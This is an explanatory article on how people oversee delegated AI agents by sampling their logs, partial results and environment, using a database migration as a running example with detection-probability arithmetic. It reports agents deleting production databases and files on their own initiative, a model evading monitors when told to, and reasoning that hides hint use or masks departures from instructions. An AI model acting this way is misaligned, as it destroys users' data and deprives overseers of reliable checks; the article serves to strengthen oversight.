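# Monitoring a delegated agent by sampling its activity, partial results and environment

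## What does it mean to watch a delegated agent by sampling?

Monitoring by sampling means that the person who delegated a task inspects the work only at chosen moments while it is under way, and steps in if something has gone wrong. Factory inspectors and control-room operators did this long before there were AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task through many actions of their own. The method is hard to avoid with AI agents because an agent can produce more in an hour than its user can read in a day.

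Suppose a company's owner asks an agent to move customer records from an old database to a new one. The job takes 200 steps of three minutes each, from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. In the first 20 steps, the agent works out how the fields in the old database match those in the new one. In the next 160, it copies the records in batches, and billing for each customer runs from the new database as soon as their record arrives. In the last 20, it compares the two databases, connects the company's remaining programs to the new one and deletes the old one. The owner has other work and checks on the agent now and then.

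### What the owner hands over

The owner is the delegator, who hands over the task and answers for the result. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) defines delegation as A needing or liking an action of B's and including it in A's own plan. A delegates both the action and the result it should bring about. For example, if the owner plans to shut down the old system by the end of the month, the migration is one part of that plan, and the agent carries it out.

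A delegator can fully specify the elementary actions an agent executes (closed delegation) or specify only a result and let the agent find the way (open delegation). The migration is open, because the owner asked for the records to be in the new database without writing down the 200 steps. Falcone and Castelfranchi attribute open delegation partly to the delegator's ignorance, since the work often requires local and current knowledge that the delegator lacks. This makes checking harder, because the owner has no script to compare each action against. An unfamiliar action may be a deviation (a mistake or violation that can lead to harm) or a sensible method she hadn't thought of.

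*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for delegation among people and AI agents, defines delegation more broadly, to include assigning authority and responsibility, along with accountability for outcomes. In the example, the agent holds the passwords to both databases, but the owner still has to answer to the customers. The framework recommends that both sides agree on monitoring before the work begins, including how often progress is reported and whether the delegator or a third party may inspect the data directly.

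### Control as feedback plus intervention

Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999) described control as an action that checks whether another action has succeeded or whether some state of the world holds. *Tuning the Agent Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2002) gives a fuller account, in which control consists of feedback and intervention. The delegator gets feedback on how the work is going by observing the agent, receiving its messages, or seeing its products and their consequences. She intervenes by changing the course of the task before the agent has finished it.

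The owner needs both to see what the agent is doing and to be able to intervene. If she is on a train and can read the agent's log but cannot reach the system, she may see wrong addresses entering the new database and be unable to do anything about them. If she has a stop button but no log, she can only leave the agent alone or interrupt it without knowing whether its work is good. Even with both, she may get the feedback too late to act on it. If she learns at five past six that the addresses are wrong, after the agent has deleted the old database, she can no longer change the migration.

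Research on people who supervise machines also pairs sampling with control. *Supervisory sampling and control*, a study in NASA's archive of technical reports, defines a process supervisor as a person who decides when to sample the process and what setting to give it. Participants in its experiment had to predict a randomly wandering signal, and were penalized both for sampling it and for the gap between their setting and the signal. They fell short of the best strategy in several consistent ways.

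According to the 1999 paper, the delegator can do the monitoring, give it to a third party, leave it to the agent, or give it up altogether. In the migration, the third party might be a database specialist or a second program, and the agent might check itself by counting the rows it has copied. Self-checking takes little effort, but the owner then has to rely on the agent's account of its own work. The difficulty grows when the agent passes part of the job to another agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the first agent monitor the second and send the owner signed reports, while the owner monitors the first agent's ability to monitor. They add that this works only if the owner can trust that ability, for instance because an outside body has certified it.

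### Two aims

*Trust and control* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) distinguishes two purposes of checking. "Pushing or influencing control" is meant to prevent the violation or mistake itself. The owner uses it when she tells the agent in the morning that she will open some batches during the day, hoping it will take more care (whether AI agents respond to such a prospect is a separate empirical question). "Safety, correction, or adjustment control" is meant to keep a deviation, if one happens, from leading to failure or damage. The owner uses it when she finds a fault at noon and acts before it harms any customer.

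The first aim depends on the agent expecting a check, so an inspection that comes too late to rescue anything can still serve it if the agent expected that inspection. The second depends entirely on when the check takes place and how good it is, whether or not the agent knows about it.

An owner can check on her agent and still trust it enough to delegate. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that control excludes trust only in a narrow sense, meaning reliance on the agent's own willingness and competence. The broader trust that someone needs in order to rely on another's action can rest partly on control. An owner who would never let an agent work unchecked on her customer records for ten hours might well let it work that long if she can look in every hour. Control also requires trust, since the owner must believe that the checks work and that whoever carries them out is competent. Control can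 also make the agent more or less reliable, depending on the circumstances.

### Looking by the clock and looking by phase

The 2002 paper gives two ways to time feedback. The first depends only on time, so the owner looks every hour, whatever the agent is doing. The second follows the phases of the work, so she looks when the agent has finished matching the fields at nine o'clock, when it has copied the last batch at five, and before it deletes the old database.

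An owner who checks at the end of each phase sees a finished piece of work, which is easier to judge. If she checks by the clock instead, she may look in the middle of a batch, when half the fields are empty because the agent has not filled them yet, and raise a false alarm if she mistakes this for a fault. But phases can be long. The one between nine and five covers 160 of the 200 steps, so an owner who checked only at the end of each phase would see nothing for eight hours. She can combine the two methods by checking the finished field list and then checking hourly during the copying.

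### Five interventions

Suppose she looks at noon and finds that the agent has been filling the invoice field for business customers with the e-mail address of a former contact. The first business customers arrived in the new database at half past eleven, at the end of step 70, and the billing program will send out the day's invoices at half past one. She can use any of the five kinds of intervention that Falcone and Castelfranchi's 2002 paper distinguishes.

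She can stop the task, which is quick but leaves the company's records spread over two databases. She can substitute for the agent in some or all of the work, for example by filling in the invoice addresses herself while the agent copies everything else. She can correct the delegation by changing the task, so that the agent moves only private customers and leaves the business customers where they are. She can also keep the task but change how tightly she constrains it. She might specify that every invoice address must come from the field for the current contact, or she might loosen the constraints, which the paper calls abstraction, by dropping an instruction of hers that had caused the trouble and letting the agent choose its method. Finally, she can repair the delegation by leaving the agent's work as it is and adding an action that the goal requires, in this case a second pass over the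 business customers to replace the wrong addresses.

Stopping the agent requires hardly any diagnosis, but for the other four the owner has to understand at least roughly what went wrong. How much time she has for that depends on what she could still undo. Tomašev and colleagues treat reversibility as the main consideration. After a reversible failure, a delegator may automatically hand the subtask to another agent, but a failure in an irreversible and highly critical task calls for immediate termination or escalation to a human. They note that urgent cases need responses prepared beforehand. In the migration, stopping the agent at noon would not keep the billing program from sending invoices at half past one. The owner would have to intervene in that program as well, and she would lose time if she had not already worked out how to hold back the invoices.

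### How sampling differs from other checks

Tomašev and colleagues divide monitoring into continuous, periodic and event-triggered. Sampling includes periodic monitoring as well as checks at irregular or random moments. In continuous monitoring, the owner, or a program on her behalf, follows all 200 steps. This takes ten hours of attention and leaves no fault unobserved, though the observer may not recognise a fault when it appears. Event-triggered monitoring raises an alert only when something specified in advance occurs, such as a mismatch between the number of rows read and the number written. It takes few resources to run. But the row counts would still match if the invoice addresses were wrong, whereas an owner looking through a few records could notice the wrong addresses without having foreseen that kind of fault.

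Outcome-level monitoring, as Tomašev and colleagues call it, checks only the finished result. This is often enough when the delegator can undo or discard the work, as with a draft letter. They consider process-level monitoring, which follows the work as it proceeds, essential for tasks that are long-running or critical, and for tasks where the way the work is done matters as much as its outcome. The migration runs long and ends with a deletion, so checking only at six o'clock would be a poor safeguard.

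An approval gate puts the check before the action. For example, the agent may not delete the old database until the owner has looked at the new one and agreed. Under sampling, the agent keeps working whether or not anyone is looking, and the delegator has to keep up. A gate delays the action it covers, but the delegator no longer has to keep up with the agent to check that action, which is why gates come up again as a remedy where sampling fails.

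Sampling can also mean choosing whole tasks out of many. A firm that carries out 500 migrations a year might inspect 25 of them from beginning to end. It can then estimate how often its agents go wrong, but the inspections won't reveal errors in the other 475 migrations. When a firm instead checks a single migration at several moments, a later check may still find a fault that an earlier one missed. For example, a fault missed at noon may be found at one o'clock if it is still in the database.

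Both kinds occur together when one person oversees several agents at once. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "span of control" from organisation studies, where it means the number of workers a manager can effectively manage. They consider it crucial to establish how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. A supervisor who checks 20 agents in turn, for three minutes each, returns to each one once an hour.

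### Five quantities

Whether an owner checks in time depends on a few quantities. The values below are for an owner who checks hourly from nine to five and reads the latest five steps each time.

| Quantity | Meaning | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling interval (T) | The time or number of steps between two checks | 60 minutes, or 20 steps |
| Coverage (p) | The share of steps or items that the delegator checks | 45 of 200 steps, or 22.5% |
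| Detection probability (q) | The chance that a check recognises a deviation that is visible at that moment | 0.8, if she would notice the wrong addresses four times in five |
| Response time (r) | The time from recognition to an effective intervention | 15 minutes, to stop the agent and hold back the invoices |
| Time to damage (W) | The time from the first visible sign of a deviation to the point where nobody can prevent the harm any longer | 120 minutes, from 11:30 to 13:30 |

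At 11:00 the new database shows no sign of the fault. The first sign appears at 11:30, so the owner can first notice it at the noon check. If she does, the detection delay (the time from the first visible sign to recognition) is 30 minutes, and she has the fault under control by 12:15. If she misses it at noon, the 1:00 check still leaves her 15 minutes to spare. By 2:00 the invoices are gone. The control works only if the detection delay plus the response time is shorter than the time to damage.

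If she checked every three hours, she would look at eleven, two and five. The first check comes before the wrong addresses appear and the others come after the invoices have left, so she could not catch this fault in time, however attentive she was. Coverage matters less here, because the wrong addresses remain in the database and she can find them at noon without having read the step that put them there. It would matter a good deal if the agent had instead opened a salary file and closed it again, because the only trace might be a single line in its log, which she could miss if that step was not among the 45.

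Even the time to damage depends on where she looks. The wrong addresses became visible in the database at half past eleven, but they came from the list of matching fields that the agent had completed by nine. If she had read and understood that list at nine, she would have had four and a half hours before the damage instead of two.

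## What can be sampled: the activity, the partial results or the environment?

The owner of the customer database can read what the agent has been doing (its activity), open what it has produced so far (a partial result), or check the systems and people that its work can affect (the environment). Where she looks determines which deviations she can find, how early she can find them, and how much she has to rely on the agent's own account.

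### The activity

The owner checks the activity by reading the latest steps in the log. Each entry might contain a command, the database's reply and a sentence or two of explanation from the agent. Reading five steps may take her ten minutes, and she has to know enough about databases to tell an odd command from a harmless one. A program could read every step for her, but this would take compute. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all tool use in the public deployment of its model GPT-6 Astra, "with significant compute cost".

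Suppose the disk fills up at half past twelve and the agent decides to delete some temporary tables, but its command also matches the archive of old invoices. The mistake appears first in the log, before or just as the database runs the command. If the agent announced its plan two steps earlier, the owner has six minutes to object. An hourly check has about a one in ten chance of falling within those six minutes, so she will usually read the command afterwards. If she has a backup, she can still use the log to see exactly what to restore.

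Other mistakes leave nothing unusual in the log. A line reporting that the agent copied 1,000 records is the same whether the addresses in them are right or wrong. The agent made the mistake in the step where it matched the fields, and an owner who reads five steps an hour may never see that step.

Some parts of a log entry rely more on the agent's account than others. If the database itself records each command, the person monitoring the agent can treat the command as fact. The agent supplies the description of what the command was for and the reasoning behind it.

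### The partial results

To check a partial result, the owner opens some records in the new database and compares them with the same records in the old one. She has to know what a correct record looks like, but she doesn't have to understand the agent's method. A random sample of 20 records will include at least one bad record about 88% of the time if the agent has corrupted one in ten, but only about 18% of the time if it has corrupted one in a hundred. A program can check every record, but only for faults that someone can write down as a rule, such as an empty address field.

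Corrupted records appear in the partial results from the first bad batch. The wrong field match appears earlier in the log, but a check that comes an hour late can still find the corrupted records. The records do not show how the agent made them. If it had used a free website to reformat the addresses, they would look better than before, even though the website's operator, a stranger, would have a copy.

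Some work is hard to judge at any stage. Tomašev and colleagues write that a program can check mathematical proofs and formally verified code, while open-ended research needs labour-intensive oversight or a highly trusted agent. They propose splitting a task until a test or proof can verify the output of each part. The migration, for example, could be split into small batches, each with its own totals to compare. In their framework, a partial result that fails such a test is also a reason to step in.

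The owner hardly relies on the agent's account if she opens the records herself, unlike when she leaves the checking to the agent.

### The environment

A check of the environment covers anything the agent's work could affect. The owner might look at the server load, new files and who can open them, sent e-mail, and customer complaints. She needs access to several systems, and figures from a normal day for comparison.

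Suppose the agent copies records so fast that the company's web shop, which runs on the same server, stops responding. Every command and record is correct, so the trouble shows only in the server's load and the shop's response times. Or suppose the agent saves a copy of the customer list in a folder it takes to be internal, but a former supplier still has access. The log contains an ordinary save command, so the owner has to check the folder's sharing settings or the list of people who have opened the file to discover the leak.

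Checks on the environment often come late, since customers are already leaving by the time the shop slows down. The owner can sometimes still act in time, as with the folder, which she can close after the agent saves the file but before the supplier opens it. It can also be hard to trace a change in the environment to its cause. The server may be slow because of the monthly payroll run, and if fifty agents each add 2% to the load, none of them looks at fault. The advantage of these checks is that the owner hardly depends on the agent's account, as long as the agent cannot edit the readings.

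| Deviation | Activity | Partial result | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong deletion command | Early, in the command or the plan before it | Late, if the new database needed the deleted data | Late, when another program cannot find the data |
| Corrupted records | Early, but only in the step that matched the fields | From the first bad batch | Late, when invoices go astray |
| Overloaded server | Not visible in correct commands | Never | As soon as the load rises |
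| Leaked file | Looks like an ordinary save | Never | As soon as someone reads the sharing settings |

### Comparing two objects

A supervisor may miss an error when looking at one source but spot it easily when comparing two. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise existing AI agents on five tasks, including booking a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and what the screenshot showed. In the travel task, for example, the agent listed a click on July 4 as the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9 selected. A user who read only the list would have found nothing wrong, and the screenshot alone would have revealed the error only to a user who remembered the date they had asked for.

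Participants typically began with the final screenshot. If it looked wrong, they skimmed the list of actions or the screen recording, then went through the steps from the beginning, reading each description alongside its screenshot. Some products don't allow this because they provide a recording but no list of actions to compare it with.

Even with both sources, participants missed an error in five of the 40 trials. Two of these trials were hotel bookings, where it was unclear what counted as an error because the agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. The other three involved a cooking video game. Participants noticed that the result was wrong but overlooked the original mistake, because the agent carried on and they expected it to correct itself. The study had only eight participants, so it is better evidence of the kinds of error that occur than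 of how often they occur.

Comparing the log with the result also fails to reveal an error when both follow from the same misunderstanding. If the agent mistakes the former contact for the person who should receive invoices, it will log that it copied the former contact's address, and the record will contain that address. The owner will find the error only if she compares either one with what she asked for.

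### Five dimensions of monitoring

Tomašev and colleagues classify monitoring along five dimensions and give a lighter and a more intensive option for each.

| Dimension | Lighter option | More intensive option |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The final outcome | The process, including intermediate states, resources used and methods |
| Observability | Indirect: inferring progress from changes in a shared environment | Direct: asking the agent for its status or receiving reports from it |
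| Transparency | Black-box: inputs and outputs only | White-box: also the agent's reasoning, decision logic and memory |
| Privacy | The agent reveals its data and partial results | The agent proves that its work is correct without revealing the data |
| Topology | The delegator monitors only the agent she hired | The delegator relies on signed reports about agents further down the chain |

In direct monitoring, a program can ask the agent every few minutes how far it has got, or the agent can send messages unprompted when it reaches a checkpoint or runs short of resources. An owner can also monitor indirectly, for example by counting the rows in a database the agent is building. Tomašev and colleagues consider indirect monitoring less intrusive but possibly less precise, and less feasible where the owner can't see parts of the environment. For catching deviations, the row count has an advantage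 over a status message because the agent doesn't write the count.

Black-box monitoring is common when the agent is a proprietary model or an outside service. The owner can then see what she sent the agent, what it returned and what changed in the agent's environment. White-box monitoring also shows the reasoning behind the agent's actions, which can reveal a wrong plan before the agent carries it out.

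The privacy dimension matters when the agent works with data that the delegator may not see. Suppose a payroll bureau's agent migrates salaries from one database to another for a company. The agent could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to show that the salaries in both databases add up to the same total without revealing any of them. The proof covers only the property that both sides agreed on, so it would not detect that two employees' salaries had been swapped, because the totals would still match.

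### Chains of delegation

The fifth dimension applies when the migration agent delegates part of its job, for example by hiring an outside service to clean up the addresses. The owner's agreement with her agent may give her no rights against the service. The agent may keep its supplier's identity private, and the agent and the service may use different monitoring systems or have promised different degrees of privacy. So the owner sees the service's work only through the agent's signed report.

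Tomašev and colleagues give an example of such a report, in which B states that C has completed a subtask with a quality score of 0.87, using five hours of processor time. From the signature, A can tell that the report comes from B and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether 0.87 is right or what B measured to get it. B can still miss a fault even if an outside body has certified its monitoring.

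The share of the work she sees herself shrinks quickly along the chain. If B inspects a tenth of the addresses and she re-inspects a tenth of those, she has seen 1% of C's work. She can check more without access to C, because the cleaned addresses end up in her database and she can open as many as she likes. But she cannot inspect C's environment. If the service keeps a copy of the customer list on its own computers, neither her records nor B's quality score will show it.

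### What can be inferred about actions nobody saw

An owner who samples leaves most steps unread, but she can sometimes infer how an unread step went from a later observation. *Monitoring the Execution of a Multi-Agent Plan* (Micalizio and Torasso, 2008) describes a method for making such inferences when a team of agents carries out a plan together. Each agent monitors its own actions and has a model of what every action requires and brings about.

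In their example, two agents push a heavy block to an intermediate position and then to its target, where a third agent will place another block on top. The observations are not enough to tell whether the first push worked. One of their earlier methods counted an action as successful only if its intended effects held in every state consistent with the observations, and otherwise declared a failure immediately. When observations are sparse, this causes false alarms, because an action may well have succeeded without enough evidence to prove it.

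The 2008 method leaves the outcome pending. The agent keeps all the histories that fit what it has observed and discards those that later observations contradict. If the second push succeeds, the first must have succeeded too, since the second depended on it. Both pushes become candidate causes if the second fails. The method then follows the dependencies forward to find the actions that the failure threatens, including that of the third agent, which cannot place its block on one that never arrived.

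Some actions are especially useful to observe. Micalizio and Torasso define a target action as one whose effect is needed by another agent or for the final goal, and they require the outcome of such actions to be observable because the team could not coordinate otherwise. If every pending action contributed to the target action, observing the target action's outcome is enough to determine the outcomes of them all. In simulations with up to six agents and about 60 actions, each agent needed only five milliseconds per time step on average, even on the hardware of the time, and never had to keep more than five steps of history.

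The owner can reason in the same way. Suppose the new database refuses any order whose customer is missing. Once the agent has loaded the orders, she knows that their customers are there, even if she read none of the steps that copied them. She has learned nothing about the invoice addresses, because loading an order does not require one. This kind of inference needs a plan that lists the dependencies. Micalizio and Torasso assume that the plan is sound and that failures come from unexpected events, but an owner who left the method to the agent may have no such plan.

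Some deviations leave no trace that later observation can detect. In *Monitoring norms*, a survey of ways to check whether agents keep to rules, Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith (2018) call a monitor partial if it cannot tell two different courses of events apart. If the log records only changes to files, for example, the owner cannot tell, even by reading every line, whether the agent broke a rule against opening the salary file. She can have the system log reads as well, or weaken the rule to one her monitor can check, such as a ban on copying salaries into the new database. Dastani and colleagues add that some rules remain uncheckable in practice even with all the data, because the computation would take too long.

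### Does process monitoring earn its extra cost?

Following the process takes more attention than inspecting the outcome, and people's attention fades. Tomašev and colleagues note that people detect errors less reliably when they have to verify long reasoning traces and keep switching between contexts. The extra effort is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents problems that checking the final result would not.

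Checking partial results can save time. In a later experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 48 people completed tasks 13.54% faster when they confirmed the work at intermediate points chosen by a mathematical model than when they confirmed it only at the end. They saved time by finding errors before the agent had built further steps on them. But the researchers had designed the tasks to include agent failures. With an agent that seldom goes wrong, most intermediate checks would find no errors, and participants in the earlier study were content with fewer checks when the agent was accurate.

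Process monitoring can also reveal errors that the outcome conceals. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of language models that inspect other models' reasoning, points out that a monitor that can check only conclusions will accept flawed reasoning. This may not matter for a calculation that nobody will repeat. But if the agent has matched the fields using a faulty rule that happens to work for private customers, the error will matter as soon as there is a business customer.

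The most intensive kind of monitoring includes the agent's reasoning. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) propose measuring the value of that reasoning by comparing what a monitor catches when it sees only the agent's actions with what another catches when it sees the reasoning as well. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports such a comparison for models that run the same layers several times before producing each piece of text. Monitors that saw only the actions or final answers did much worse than monitors that saw the reasoning. In several examples, a small model's reasoning explicitly described how a cue in the question had led to its answer, but the answer left this out, even though the instructions asked for a brief explanation.

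In the migration, following the process is more useful for some steps than for others. The list of matching fields is worth reading because the wrong invoice addresses came from it. The 160 copying steps are nearly identical, so she will usually learn more from opening 20 of the records they produced than from reading 20 of the commands.

### How far to rely on the agent's written reasoning

Language models that work as agents typically write out a chain of thought, in which they reason towards the next action. An overseer may want to sample this text because a bad plan may appear there before the agent acts on it. Davies and Bearman list the conditions that must hold for this to be useful. The model must need the written text for complex reasoning, people must be able to read it, and it must match the computation the model performs. The monitor must also recognise harmful behaviour in the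 text, and catch more than it would from the actions alone.

A model's written reasoning doesn't have to record everything to be useful for monitoring. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) requires only that, when a harmful action needs reasoning, the incriminating part appears in a form the monitor can read. The paper treats readability, faithfulness (whether the text reflects the model's real reasoning) and consistency between the reasoning and the output as separate properties. For example, a model could write a safe plan in clear English and then do something harmful.

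A common test of faithfulness is to slip a hint into a question and see whether a model that followed the hint admits it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier evaluations in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so as little as 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In the paper's own study of open-weight reasoning models, a keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their answers. The 87.5% figure may be too high, since a text can contain a keyword without admitting the hint's influence. The gap is still a good reason to read the reasoning as well as the explanation given with the answer.

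*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single steps from the written reasoning of 16 models to see whether the answer changed. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps made a difference. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained specifically to reason, the share was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks and 24% on the sixth, a set of medical questions. The figures below 18% come from sentiment classification and school mathematics, which a strong model may manage without writing anything down. The results show that an explanation can read well and have had little to do with the answer, but they don't show that such a model could plan a long and complicated deviation without leaving a trace in its text.

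An agent's reasoning can reassure an overseer even as the agent departs from its task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models that had to stay faithful to a source document. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning texts, the model described the source as misinformation and then produced an output that departed from it. Such reasoning looks responsible, and a monitor can recognise the departure only if it also has the original instruction. When GPT-4o failed, it typically discussed the document's structure and never mentioned that it was overriding the content. DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81.3% of cases, so the problem varies a good deal between models.

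Overseers can learn less from the reasoning of the newest models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When the company instructed the model to avoid detection, its monitors missed some of the misbehaviour. Such instructions don't fully explain the decrease, because the system card, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, also describes one in the standard evaluations. OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if the monitor relied on the reasoning, a model that reveals less would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

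Other developers describe a similar trend. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remained legible and informative. They also report that Anthropic has voiced similar concerns about its most powerful models. None of the three companies publishes figures on all the conditions that Davies and Bearman list, and most of what they publish comes from private tests that outsiders cannot easily repeat. Safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about its reported looped design. They feared that other companies would extend this design until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

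A suspicious sentence in the reasoning is therefore a good reason for the owner of the database to stop the agent and look more closely, but finding none should give her little reassurance. If the agent writes that it will use the current contact's address for invoices, she knows which field to check, but she still has to open a record and check it.

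## How likely is a check to catch harm in time?

The owner of the customer database can open the right record and still be too late. Simple arithmetic shows how likely she is to be in time, but each step depends on assumptions that may not hold for a real agent.

### The average detection delay

Suppose the owner checks at a fixed interval T and a check takes no time. Suppose also that a deviation stays visible once it appears, and that its first sign is equally likely to appear at any moment between two checks. If every check succeeds, she discovers the deviation at the next one. The detection delay then ranges from zero to T and averages T/2, or 30 minutes with hourly checks.

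Now suppose that each check recognises the deviation only with probability q, whatever happened at the earlier checks. She then needs 1/q checks on average. The first comes after T/2 on average, and each further check adds a full interval, so the mean delay is

T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

With hourly checks, the mean delay before a fault is found is 45 minutes if q, the chance that a check finds the fault, is 0.8, and 90 minutes if q is 0.5. Hasty checks every half hour with a q of 0.5 have the same mean delay, 45 minutes, as careful hourly checks with a q of 0.8.

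Quality engineers use the same formula. Ho (2023), in *Shewhart control chart*, applies it to a factory that regularly measures a few items from the production line and raises an alarm when their average strays too far from normal. Ho also points out that checking more often causes more false alarms. With the usual alarm limits, chance variation causes one about every 370 hours if the factory checks hourly, and about every 185 hours if it checks every half hour.

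### The chance of acting in time

Let W be the time between the first sign of a problem and the damage, and r the time the owner needs to respond. She can prevent the harm only if a check detects the problem within W − r of the first sign. If r is at least as long as W, she cannot prevent the harm however often she checks.

With perfect checks, the chance that one falls within this window is the length of the window divided by the interval, up to a maximum of 1:

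min(1, (W − r)/T)

If T is 30 minutes, W is 20 and r is 5, the window lasts 15 minutes and she has a 50% chance of catching the harm in time, even though her mean detection delay is also 15 minutes. Cutting the response time from five minutes to two would raise her chance to 60%, and so would checking every 25 minutes instead of every 30.

If she checks every five minutes, three checks fall within the same window. With q at 0.8, the probability that all three miss the deviation is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so her chance of catching it in time is 99.2%.

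The window usually isn't a whole number of intervals. In the migration, W is 120 minutes and r is 15, so the window is 105 minutes, or 1.75 hourly intervals. One check always falls within it, and a second does 75% of the time. Her average chance is therefore 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.96, or 92%. With a check every three hours, it drops to 47%. For the wrong invoice addresses, her chance was 96% because two checks came early enough.

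### When the time to damage varies

So far W has been a fixed number, but an owner seldom knows it in advance. Maintenance engineers have the same problem with machines that develop a defect some time before they break down. Wang's *Delay Time Modelling* describes a method that treats this period as random. The period begins when an inspection could first reveal the defect and ends when the machine fails, so it corresponds to W.

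The length of the warning period depends partly on who inspects and where. In Wang's example, a car's exhaust falls off because a bracket has rusted through. The driver gets practically no warning, but a mechanic looking under the car could have seen the rust weeks or months earlier. If bolts work loose instead, the driver may feel the vibration for days.

Variation in W can greatly reduce the chance of timely detection, even if the average stays the same. Suppose W still averages 20 minutes but follows an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and a few are very long. With r at five minutes, perfect checks every half hour catch 40% of deviations in time instead of 50%. Checks every five minutes with q at 0.8 catch 65% instead of 99.2%. About 22% of deviations cause harm within five minutes, before the owner could respond, so even someone who watched continuously would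 prevent only 78%.

The exponential distribution is a convenient assumption, and an owner would need records of past faults to know whether it fits her agent. Wang's basic model also assumes that defects arise at a constant rate, that the warning time does not depend on when they arise, and that inspectors find and repair every defect present. Wang found no support for perfect inspection in the case studies, so a second model assumes that an inspection finds each defect with a fixed probability.

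### Persistent faults and single acts

An owner may also pick steps at random instead of looking at fixed times. Suppose that she checks each step with probability p (her coverage), deciding separately for each one, and recognises a visible deviation with probability q. She then finds it in any one step with probability pq. If it is visible in n steps and her checks succeed or fail independently, she finds it at least once with probability

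1 − (1 − pq)^n

If a reviewer reads 5% of an agent's steps and spots a visible deviation in 80% of the steps she reads (q = 0.8), she has a 4% chance of catching it at each step. If the deviation stays visible for 20 steps, her chance of catching it rises to 56%, and it reaches 95% after 74 steps. If the deviation is visible in only one step, her chance stays at 4%, and she would have to read 70% of all steps to raise it to 56%.

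Sampling therefore suits persistent faults far better than single acts. An agent that writes the wrong address in every batch gives the owner 20 chances an hour to notice, while an agent that opens the salary file once gives her one. Some single acts leave a lasting trace, such as a missing table, that she can find at any later check, though perhaps too late. The formula gives her chance of ever finding the deviation. To get her chance of preventing the harm, she can count only the steps within W − r.

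A single destructive act may involve no such steps. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* recounts how an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. According to the founder, the agent ran into a credentials problem during a routine task, decided on its own to delete a storage volume, and did so in nine seconds. Someone checking every five minutes would have had a 3% chance of looking during those nine seconds, and hardly any time to respond.

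According to Tom's Hardware, the cloud provider restored the founder's data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of holding deletions for 48 hours before they take effect. During that delay a deletion is a persistent fault, so a check can find it while it can still be cancelled. If the owner needs one hour to cancel it, checking once a day with q at 0.8 gives a 95% chance of catching it in time.

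### How fast the damage grows

W marks a single deadline, after which nobody can prevent the harm. But often the damage builds up gradually, and the owner can still limit it after it has begun.

If harm grows steadily, the average loss is proportional to the mean detection delay plus the response time. Suppose a billing program sends one wrong invoice a minute. If hourly checks always detect the problem and the response time is 15 minutes, the company sends an average of 45 wrong invoices before someone stops the program. Checking every half hour reduces the average to 30, and more frequent checks bring it closer to 15 but never below it.

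Damage that doubles is harder to contain. Suppose several agents copy a faulty file from one another, and the number of faulty copies doubles every ten minutes, starting from one. If checks never miss the problem, hourly checks leave an average of 43 faulty copies by the time the owner has responded, and half-hourly checks leave between nine and ten. The 15-minute response time now multiplies the damage by 2.8 instead of adding a fixed amount. Missing an hourly check is worse, because the number grows 64-fold before the next one. With q at 0.8, these rare misses account for most of the expected damage, which has no upper limit unless something else stops the copying.

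When the damage comes all at once, as with a batch of invoices that goes out at 1:30, the owner can prevent it only by acting before then, so the average delay doesn't matter.

| Damage | Measure | Check every 60 minutes | Check every 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by one invoice a minute | Average number of wrong invoices | 45 | 30 |
| Doubles every ten minutes | Average number of faulty copies | 43 | 9.5 |
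| Comes all at once after 45 minutes | Chance of preventing it | 50% | 100% |

All the figures assume perfect checks and a response time of 15 minutes.

Even when an agent does damage at a steady rate, it can finish before a person can stop it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that an agent running on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At an even pace, that is almost 480 files a second. To save any files, an owner who checked every five minutes and needed one minute to respond would have had to check within the first 40 seconds. She would have had a 13% chance of doing so, and would then have saved about 9,600 files on average.

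### Counting time in steps

Because agents work at different speeds, researchers often measure the time to damage in steps. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. After each step, they assigned the agent a risk level based on the sensitivity of the data it had read, the power of its tools and whether anyone could undo its actions. From these runs, they estimated the probability that an agent at a given level would commit a violation within five steps.

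The chance of a violation within five steps depended heavily on the task. In research and communication tasks, it was 85% even for an agent at the second-lowest risk level. In data handling it was 56% to 67% from any level, and in system administration and debugging it stayed below 5%. A program that looked up these probabilities at every step flagged 94.7% of the violations in the test runs, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. It also flagged 11.8% of the runs without a violation.

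In the migration, 3.7 steps would take 11 minutes. An owner who checks every 20 steps has less than a one in five chance of checking during that time, so 11 minutes' warning is mainly useful to a program that can pause the agent without waiting for the owner.

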